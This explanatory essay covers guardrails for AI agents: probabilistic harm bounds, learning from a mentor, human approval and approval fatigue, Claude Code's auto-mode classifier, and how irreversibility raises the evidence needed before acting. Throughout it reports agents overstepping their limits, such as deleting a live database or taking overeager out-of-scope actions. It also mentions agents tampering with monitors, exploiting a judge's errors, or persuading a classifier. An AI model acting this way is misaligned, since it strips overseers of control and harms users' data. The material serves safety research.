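The case for using the average, as the expected-loss rule does, depends on accurate weights. If they are accurate, deletions like this one do harm 0.68% of the time, and a guardrail that reports 50% blocks a lot of useful work. But the weights depend on a starting guess. If the guess for shared storage was ten times too low relative to the other theories, the average should have been 4.8%, well above the 2% bar. The cautious bound tolerates this kind of error better because it only requires that the true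 theory's starting weight isn't too small.

It does require the true theory to be among those the agent considers. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Someone keeps tossing a fair coin, and the agent has only two theories, that the coin favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The agent swings forever between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

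Adding theories makes it more likely that one of them is true, but also makes the guardrail more cautious. With 1,000 theories of equal starting weight, 95% confidence requires a cut-off below 0.00005, so an alarming theory can remain under consideration with very little support.

The approach helps when the agent could interfere with its own monitoring. One theory might define harm as data loss, and another as data loss that the monitoring system records. While the monitoring works, the two theories predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour either. With a low enough cut-off, the guardrail will probably keep both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the monitor as harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt.

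### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the ten arms has ten features that are either on or off, and only certain features, unknown to the agent, count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features that are on, and each pull adds random noise. If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the average reward of a typical best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

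An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and several limits on the chance of an explosion per pull.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward and caution |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the hidden list | Almost none with a low limit, many with a limit of 10% | Generally more reward than averaging |
| Averages over theories | None with a low limit, frequent with higher ones | Generally less reward than with the hidden list |
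| Most alarming theory, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent | Rarely rejects an arm; more reward up to a point, then early deaths reduce it |
| Most alarming theory, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to averaging, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to averaging, sometimes less reward |
| Most alarming theory, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Rejects almost every arm and earns little |
| Largest product of weight and harm | Few | About as cautious as $\alpha$ near 0 |

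Even perfect knowledge doesn't make a 10% limit safe, because 25 pulls at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

The results for the cautious guardrail are discouraging. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists with equal starting weights, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The middling values of $\alpha$ that performed about as well as averaging are probably far higher. With a large $\alpha$, the guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for the safer arms. It usually underestimated the risk for arms with a 50% chance of exploding.

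The test favours averaging in one respect. The hidden lists come from the distribution that the agent assumes, so the agent's average is calibrated. The cautious rule should help more when the starting weights are badly wrong, but the experiment doesn't include that case.

The weights are also much harder to calculate outside a toy problem. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes to train neural networks to estimate them, and argues that more computing power would make the estimates more accurate and the guardrail safer. But the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors, just as a search through many plans can exploit a judge's errors. Bengio lists this as an open problem, along with excessive caution.

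A bar on the absolute risk can also block every option when doing nothing is dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail for an AI that makes predictions. It withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with abstaining. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm.)

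### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that, at each step, sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. If it asks, the mentor's action goes ahead and the agent learns what it was. The agent never learns how dangerous an action was. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all the steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's own chance.

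The agent also needs a way to apply what it learns, so the researchers assume that advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent does in one situation what the mentor would do in another, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, they prove that no method works in general if the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor for help falls towards zero as the task gets longer. In the worst case, the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe then approaches 100%, even with a mentor who never causes one.

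Suppose an agent faces a million decisions and may ask a mentor 1,000 questions. The situations lie along a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with a coin toss deciding which. The agent can't use an answer about one section to learn about the others, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 of them. It will choose the risky action about 450,000 times. If each of these choices has a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly avoid it by always choosing the safe action.

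The agent fails because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the policies in the class can give every combination of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "delete any volume older than $x$ days" have a VC dimension of 1. Some rule deletes a 20-day-old volume and another keeps it, but no rule deletes a 10-day-old volume and keeps a 20-day-old one.

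A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations have some randomness, so that an adversary can't choose each one exactly. If an adversary can, the proof needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. At random times it asks the mentor what to do and uses the answer to update the weights. Otherwise it picks a policy according to the weights and finds the action that policy would take. If the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it, and if not, it asks the mentor. Mistakes are rare because the agent learns from the mentor's answers, and the similarity test limits the harm each mistake can do.

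As the planned number of steps grows, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero. A longer task can have a lower total risk because the agent knows the length in advance and demands a closer match for longer tasks before it acts alone.

### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent does well if it is about as safe as the mentor in the situations that come up. But an agent's actions also determine which situations come up. An agent that deletes a database in the first minute has failed, even if it then behaves exactly as the mentor would with no database.

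*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) deals with this by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. It splits the shortfall into the part due to reaching worse situations and the part due to choosing worse actions in the situations reached. It proves that any method that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also keeps the total shortfall small. On average, both the shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero, even if some actions are irreversible and the agent never sees the same situation twice.

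The guaranteed limit on the share of steps where the agent asks a question can fall extremely slowly as the task gets longer. If ten numbers describe each situation, the task must become about four million times as long for the limit to halve. The agent may need far fewer questions in practice, and the researchers expect that a set of the mentor's past decisions would help a lot.

They also assume that the agent can measure the distance between situations perfectly. That is demanding, because the description of a situation has to include whatever makes it dangerous. At PocketOS, a detector that used only the task and the environment's name might have classified the situation as a routine staging repair. One that also recorded where the access token came from would have had a better chance of flagging something unusual.

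### Pessimism and precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with pessimism about the world. The agent collects world models, starting with the most probable, until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its beliefs. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. In the storage example, a 95% pessimistic agent would keep the separate-storage and stale-label models, and a 99.5% pessimistic agent would keep all three.

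The agent doesn't need a definition of harm to avoid dangers it has not yet seen. For any event that has never happened, such as the loss of a live database, there is a model that matches the true model of the world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward at every later step. No observation before the event can distinguish the two. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps both in the set of models it considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any action with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, it lets the mentor choose.

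Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent ever causing the event for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w},$$

where $w$ is the starting weight of the doomed copy. If $w$ is 1 in a million, keeping this chance below 5% means covering more than 99.999995% of the agent's beliefs. An initial period in which the mentor makes every decision would help, because it tends to raise the weight of the true model, and the doomed copy's weight rises with it.

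Despite its caution, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help goes to zero. In one example the agent does better, because the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and one worth half a point, while the agent learns to favour the first.

The theorem protects only against events without precedent. If someone has already lost a live database and rewards continued afterwards, those rewards refute the doomed copy for that event. The agent is also wary of harmless novelties, because it has no definition of harm to distinguish them from dangerous ones. Nobody can run the agent with a rich set of models, because the calculations are intractable.

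*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related design in which the agent considers a large negative reward possible. When the value the agent expects falls to a trigger level, its reward-seeking policy is not allowed to act. This agent is also an idealisation, because no program can always decide whether the trigger applies.

Kosoy's agent learns which actions are safe by watching an advisor. The advisor must avoid every trap, so any action it takes is safe. It must also have some minimum chance, however small, of taking the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It samples one, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and then samples again. It delegates a decision to the advisor if any hypothesis it has not ruled out implies that the advisor would never take the proposed action.

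This agent can approach the best possible performance even if the advisor usually takes mediocre actions. It also needs relatively few answers from the advisor. If it plans 16 times as far ahead, the bound on the number of delegations only about doubles. In the 2025 theorem of Plaut and colleagues, a task 16 times as long can require 14 times as many questions when ten numbers describe each situation. But Kosoy's proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and a list of hypotheses 1,000 times as long multiplies the bound on delegations by more than 30,000.

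### The true theory or a reliable mentor

| Approach | What has to be true | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | The true theory is on the list with enough starting weight | The estimated risk is probably never too low |
| Cohen and Hutter | The true world and the mentor's policy are among the models; the mentor is safe | The agent probably never causes a new kind of disaster, and eventually does at least as well as the mentor |
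| Kosoy | The true world and advisor are on a finite list; the advisor avoids every trap and sometimes takes the best action | Nearly the best possible performance, with few delegations |
| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class; the agent recognises unfamiliar situations; the mentor is safe | Nearly the mentor's safety and reward, with a falling share of questions |

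The demand for a true theory is probably easiest to meet when the agent's task is narrow. An agent can't have a complete theory of a hosting company, but a deletion can go wrong in a limited number of ways, and an obvious one to include is that the storage is shared. Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. An agent could list such stories before a deletion and treat each as true until a check rules it out. The theorem's guarantee would then no longer apply, because nobody has shown that the list is complete.

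A mentor removes the need to list every danger, but the guarantees are only as good as the mentor. A mentor's small risks also add up over many decisions, and an agent that matches the mentor's record is as dangerous as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that if an application has no almost perfectly safe mentor, it may be better to avoid that application.

These mentors also choose the actions themselves, whereas a person who approves an agent's requests, however carefully, only judges actions the agent has chosen. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never stumble into it themselves. Crane would not have chosen to delete the live database, but might well have approved a request to delete "the staging volume".

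## Human approval as a condition of acting

A person's approval can be evidence that an action is safe, because the person may notice a danger in the request. It can also give the agent authority, because some decisions belong to a particular person and an agent shouldn't make them alone, however good its evidence is. If Crane had approved a request to delete "the staging volume", the agent would have had the authority to delete it but no better reason to think it was disposable.

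### Evidence without authority, and authority without evidence

Suppose an agent proves that a volume belonging to another team is an unused copy. Deleting it would do no harm, but the agent still has no right to do so.

An agent can also have approval to act without good evidence that it is acting on the right thing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but the agent's only evidence that it had the right job was that the names were similar.

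If an owner clicks yes without reading the request, the agent has permission to act but has learned almost nothing about the danger. The permission covers only the action as the request described it, so approval to delete a staging copy doesn't authorise deleting the live database. Nor can anyone authorise the deletion of something that isn't theirs.

An agent should act only if the risk is low enough and someone with the right to decide has allowed the action. Even a very low risk shouldn't make up for missing permission. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found this happening in the automatic approver of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which rates each proposed action for authorisation and risk. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but let 16 of them through. For 15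 of those 16, it cited small, contained or reversible effects in its stated reasons.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) builds a benchmark around this distinction, with 50 scenarios that each come in four authorisation contexts.

### The test with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of how well people catch dangerous requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. The company was comparing manual approval with auto mode, in which a classifier (a language model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) makes most of the decisions. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which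 never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. This decline in the testers' attention is known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table follows from the totals.

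| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The study has limits. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. The testers had none of their own code or data at stake, so a developer guarding a real database might read more carefully. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people might catch even fewer requests that look routine, such as one to delete a misidentified volume. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. The published results don't include how often the testers refused harmless commands.

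Data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes sessions that the systems didn't flag.

Surveys suggest ordinary developers skim too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy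 problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

### How much an approval should change the estimate

An approval is evidence of safety only to the extent that people approve harmless actions more often than dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule,

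$$\text{odds of harm after a yes} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. For harmless commands, we can use the 97% approval rate from ordinary use, since nearly all ordinary commands are harmless. Dividing 0.864 by 0.97 gives 0.89, so approval should lower the odds of harm by about 11%. The table applies this ratio to a deletion with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying live data. The classifier's figure for harmless actions comes from an earlier test on different commands.

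| Who said yes | Dangerous actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Chance of harm after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, early in the session | 83% | 97% | 1 in 11,700 |
| Tester, whole study | 86.4% | 97% | 1 in 11,200 |
| Tester, after 50 prompts | 95% | 97% | 1 in 10,200 |
| Classifier | 11% | 99.6% | 1 in 90,000 |

In the running example, deleting immediately is worth nothing on average at this level of risk. Asking a reviewer as attentive as the average tester first raises the average value to about $5, before paying for the reviewer's time. Using the classifier instead raises it to about $44.

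A refusal is more informative than an approval. People refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and about 3% of harmless ones, so a refusal raises the chance that a command is dangerous from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,200.

These ratios depend heavily on the setting. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. Their approval should therefore cut the odds that an action is out of bounds by 57%, about five times the reduction in Anthropic's study. They had only 18 requests to read, all in plain language, and more than a third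 of the requests were out of bounds.

But Yan measured departures from the task, and some of those were harmless. 88% of these participants approved the most popular one, a call to the airport to confirm the flight. It's debatable whether that was a mistake, because the agent asked and the person entitled to decide said yes, which authorised the call from then on. An approval like this can validly authorise an action even when it is poor evidence that the action was part of the original task.

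### How Claude Code's classifier decides

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan unless a user or administrator chooses otherwise.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run automatically, and so do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later. The classifier handles the rest, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It works in two stages:

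1. A quick check answers yes or no to blocking the action, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
2. If the quick check flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

The classifier compares the action with a list of more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security and changing resources that the agent didn't create. It then considers a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. By default, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

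The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier, and the output because an attacker may have planted instructions in it. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from, such as a job number that the user never mentioned.

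When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. If nobody is available, the program stops.

Anthropic reported these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from real use) | Overeager actions allowed (52 from real use) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic) |
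|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed. The second stage cuts false blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. With only 52 cases, the true value of that share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

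### Consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the false permits that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. It found something that looked like approval and didn't check whether it covered everything the action would affect. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one.

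This kind of error is hard to fix with a better classifier. A model can often recognise danger from the command itself, but consent depends on what a person said and meant, and people leave a lot unsaid. Yang and colleagues tested the automatic approvers of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. One request was to delete old files connected with a range of tickets, with no mention of whose files the agent could delete. Claude Code's approver let through 54% of the actions outside the intended scope, Codex's let through 93%, and Qwen Code's let through 80%.

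In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read, so an approver could only have guessed the rule. The researchers then added a sentence stating the scope, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's misses fell to 8%, and the other two fell to between 20% and 26%. False blocks also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. Switching to stronger models without stating the scope brought no consistent improvement. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

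The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user might not think of the restriction beforehand. Still, adding one sentence about ownership helped more than using a better model, and asking for one takes little effort.

Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even when the conversation seems to contain permission. A user who wants this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This makes the user's authorization unmistakable, but it also means that some transfers are wrongly blocked.

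### What to put before a person

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but badly designed, so 39% isn't the rate at which users detect unsafe plans. But a plan is easier to judge than a shell command, because it describes the work in ordinary language and the reader knows what they asked for. Judging a shell command may require knowing what several other programs do.

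Even an expert can't always judge a command from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to remove old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so approving the same request can delete only the build files in one workspace but the source code and its entire history in another.

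The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what it does. A language model then receives a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the network connections attempted. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state. On a benchmark where harmless-looking commands hid harmful behaviour, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35% with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of the harmless versions of the same tasks. Reports of predicted effects also reduced harm, but only reports of observed effects reduced false blocks as well.

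The approver in these tests was a model, but a person would probably benefit from the same report. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, though, the report would leave out the most important detail, which is the volume to be deleted. Restoring a workspace can't undo a request that has already reached a hosting company, so Caper cuts off the network and reports only that the command tried to connect. Someone would have to look up the volume separately.

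For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). Respondents paid more attention to unexpected requests and to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The researchers recommend that requests make clear what the action will do and whether the user can reverse it, and distinguish what the agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. They also recommend letting users refuse one action without ruling out the whole approach.

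A useful request to delete the storage volume would give the volume's real identifier, its owner, the services that use it, the date of the newest backup stored elsewhere, and whether anyone can reverse the deletion. The owner's name helps the person decide whether the agent has authority, and the other details help them judge how dangerous the deletion would be.

### When to ask

Too many permission prompts cause fatigue and lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

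An automatic approver can let people review only the few actions that need their attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, an enclosed area where the agent may work freely. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted someone. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those 7, so a person had to answer only 3 questions. The reviewer also rejected 90% of a set of synthetic overeager actions, but no person would have seen the remaining one in ten or so, and the researchers warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

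When an agent asks for approval matters as much as how often it asks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for placing checkpoints within a long task to minimise the expected total time. Each checkpoint interrupts the user, but having fewer leaves more work to redo after an early mistake. In a test with 48 people, intermediate checks reduced task time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The method assumes that people can correct a mistake and redo the work. If nobody can reverse a deletion, the agent has to ask before making it, even if asking then makes the task slower.

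In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. Approval serves a different purpose in each case. It provides evidence that a change to sensitive code is safe, and it clarifies what the agent is authorized to do when an instruction is ambiguous.

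People could also decide in advance what an agent may do by setting standing rules. One group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which put off the decision, and then approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked fewer out-of-bounds actions than people who reviewed each action individually. This suggests that an "ask" rule protects people only if they are prepared to say no, though the comparison is less secure than a fully randomised one because Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group without random assignment.

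### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

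The article doesn't require a person to approve each action for most high-risk systems, but it does for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Nobody deploying such a system may act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. Under a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may come from the same organisation and may include the system's operator. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are among the areas where a false match can do the most damage, but the two-person requirement doesn't apply there if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

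Separate verification matters because a second check adds most when the two people don't share their mistakes, and adds nothing if the second person simply trusts the first. If each independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%. If each catches only 13.6%, like the testers approving commands, together they catch about 25%.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the starting dates for Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Annex I.

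## How the evidence required should rise with irreversibility

People tire of approving requests, so an operator has to choose which actions should require the strongest evidence. Irreversible actions are the obvious choice, but it is easy to confuse irreversibility with severity. Severity is the size of the damage, and irreversibility is how much of that damage nobody can repair at acceptable cost in the time available. An email with a typo can't be unsent, but it does no harm. A wrong setting that takes a booking site offline on a Saturday morning does a lot of harm, but an engineer can restore the old setting in a minute.

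Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, sort an agent's actions into four grades, which we can apply to storage:

| Grade | Example | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | List a project's volumes | There is nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Detach a volume from a service | Someone reattaches it |
| Compensable | Pay for a year of extra storage | The company cancels and loses a fee |
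| Irreversible | Delete the only copy of live data | The data is gone |

Whether an action is reversible depends on the setting as well as the command. Railway's deletion request was irreversible when the PocketOS agent sent it, but after the company changed its API, the same request could be undone within 48 hours. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists deleting data, starting financial transactions and sending messages as irreversible. That is a sensible default for an agent with no other information, but some payments can be refunded and some deletions can be undone. The label "read-only" can also mislead, because an agent that reads a password file changes nothing but can leak the password later.

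### The value of waiting

The expected-loss rule already accounts for part of the difference between reversible and irreversible actions. If someone can undo a mistake for 20 dollars, the loss is 20 dollars and the agent needs little evidence to act. But an irreversible action also prevents the agent from using information that arrives later.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this problem for land that a developer can build on at any time but nobody can restore afterwards. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Their idea is now called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

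Suppose an action gains 100 dollars with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 500. Waiting costs 10 dollars and reveals which it will be.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to undo a mistake | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait, then act only if it is safe | 0.9 × 100 − 10 | 80 |
| Act now, and undo any mistake for a total loss of 20 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 | 88 |

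Acting now is worth more than doing nothing, so it passes the simple expected-loss test. But if the agent can wait and no one could undo a mistake, acting now is still the wrong choice.

Using the same numbers, let $p$ be the chance of a mistake. Acting now is worth $100 - 600p$ if the mistake is final, and waiting is worth $90 - 100p$. Without the option to wait, the agent should act whenever $p$ is below 1 in 6. With that option, it should act immediately only if $p$ is below 1 in 50. If someone can undo the mistake for 20 dollars, that limit rises to 1 in 2. In this example, irreversibility makes the limit for immediate action 25 times stricter.

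Economists measure the benefit of waiting in two ways. If the agent waited and learned nothing, its position would be worth 30 dollars. Learning the truth raises that to 80, so the quasi-option value is 50. Subtracting the 10-dollar cost of waiting shows that waiting is worth 40 dollars more than acting now. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, equates this net figure with the option value that Dixit and Pindyck use in investment theory.

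Irreversibility alone doesn't justify a delay. In this example, the agent loses 10 dollars by waiting if it learns nothing, but gains from waiting if that exposes more than one mistake in five. An agent planning to delete a volume could first detach it for a week, which is reversible, and see whether anything stops working. The chance to find out is a much better reason for delay than a general feeling that deletion is serious.

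### Spending scrutiny where it matters

CASEL, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, is a program that decides how closely to check each action. It picks the check $m$ with the lowest value of

$$\gamma_m\,\hat p\,\hat c + \lambda k_m + \mu q_m,$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated chance that the action is wrong, $\hat c$ is the estimated consequence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma_m$ is the share of errors that remain after the check. The last two terms are the costs of computing and of bothering a person. Three actions with the same 20% chance of error can therefore get different treatment. A search runs immediately, an edit goes through a trial in a sandbox, and a money transfer goes to a person.

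The researchers tested it in a simulation, where they chose how well each check works:

| Check | Errors that remain | Where the simulation allows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Any action |
| Verification | 42% | Any action |
| Sandbox trial | 15% | Reversible actions |
| Human approval | 4% | Irreversible actions with a high estimated consequence |

Of the simulated actions, 58% were read-only, 28% reversible and 14% irreversible; none were compensable. The researchers repeated the test on 20 sets of 6,000 runs, with 20 actions in each run. A run counts as seriously harmful if at least one action goes wrong with a consequence of 0.45 or more. Every method below except "no checks" uses the same amount of computing.

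| How the system decides what to check | Runs with serious harm | Average harm per run | Actions sent to a person | Runs with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0.428 | 0% | 29.5% |
| Highest chance of error first | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% | 48.8% |
| Highest consequence first | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Highest product of the two first | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% | 46.3% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 0.123 | 8.7% | 47.0% |
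| CASEL, verification only | 15.5% | 0.194 | 0% | 46.6% |
| CASEL with a risk budget for each run | 11.8% | 0.167 | 4.3% | 45.8% |

Taking consequences into account when choosing what to check halves the number of seriously harmful runs, compared with checking whatever looks most uncertain. Simply ranking actions by probability times consequence prevents slightly more harm than CASEL's formula, but CASEL needs about 30% fewer approvals.

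When the researchers replaced the checks that depend on an action's grade with verification alone, serious harm rose from 7.0% to 15.5% of runs. They conclude that matching the check to reversibility accounts for most of the gain. But this test also removed the two strongest checks. Verifying every action takes twice the computation and still results in serious harm in 15.5% of runs, so no allocation of verification could have done much better. The method that ranks actions by chance of error had the same sandbox and approvals, matched to the same grades, and still allowed serious harm in 14.8% of runs. The gain seems to require both a strong check suited to the grade and a ranking that directs it to consequential actions.

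The risk budget made things worse. It adds up the estimated risk of the actions that run unchecked, and forces a check once the total would pass a limit. Late in a run, it forces checks on low-risk actions because earlier ones have used up the budget. The true risk was also higher than the estimate on 54% of unchecked steps, so the harm from those steps went 2% over the budget. A shield can enforce a budget because it uses an upper bound on the risk of each step, whereas CASEL used its best estimates, which are often too low even when they are well calibrated.

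The simulation's weakest assumption is that human approval removes 96% of errors. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, approval would leave about 86% of errors in place instead of 4%, making it less effective than verification even though it takes more resources. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every check, serious harm under CASEL tripled to 21.0% of runs. Even that test assumes that approvers catch nearly half of all errors. The order of the methods barely changed, and CASEL still did better than ranking by chance of error and about as well as ranking by the product. The simulation is therefore better evidence for how to rank actions than for how much harm an operator should expect.

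Asking the user a question sometimes works better than any of these checks. In another test, a tenth of the actions were based on incomplete instructions, so an action could be wrong even if the agent carried it out perfectly. Letting CASEL ask what the user meant cut serious harm from 18.5% to 8.4% of runs with the same amount of computation.

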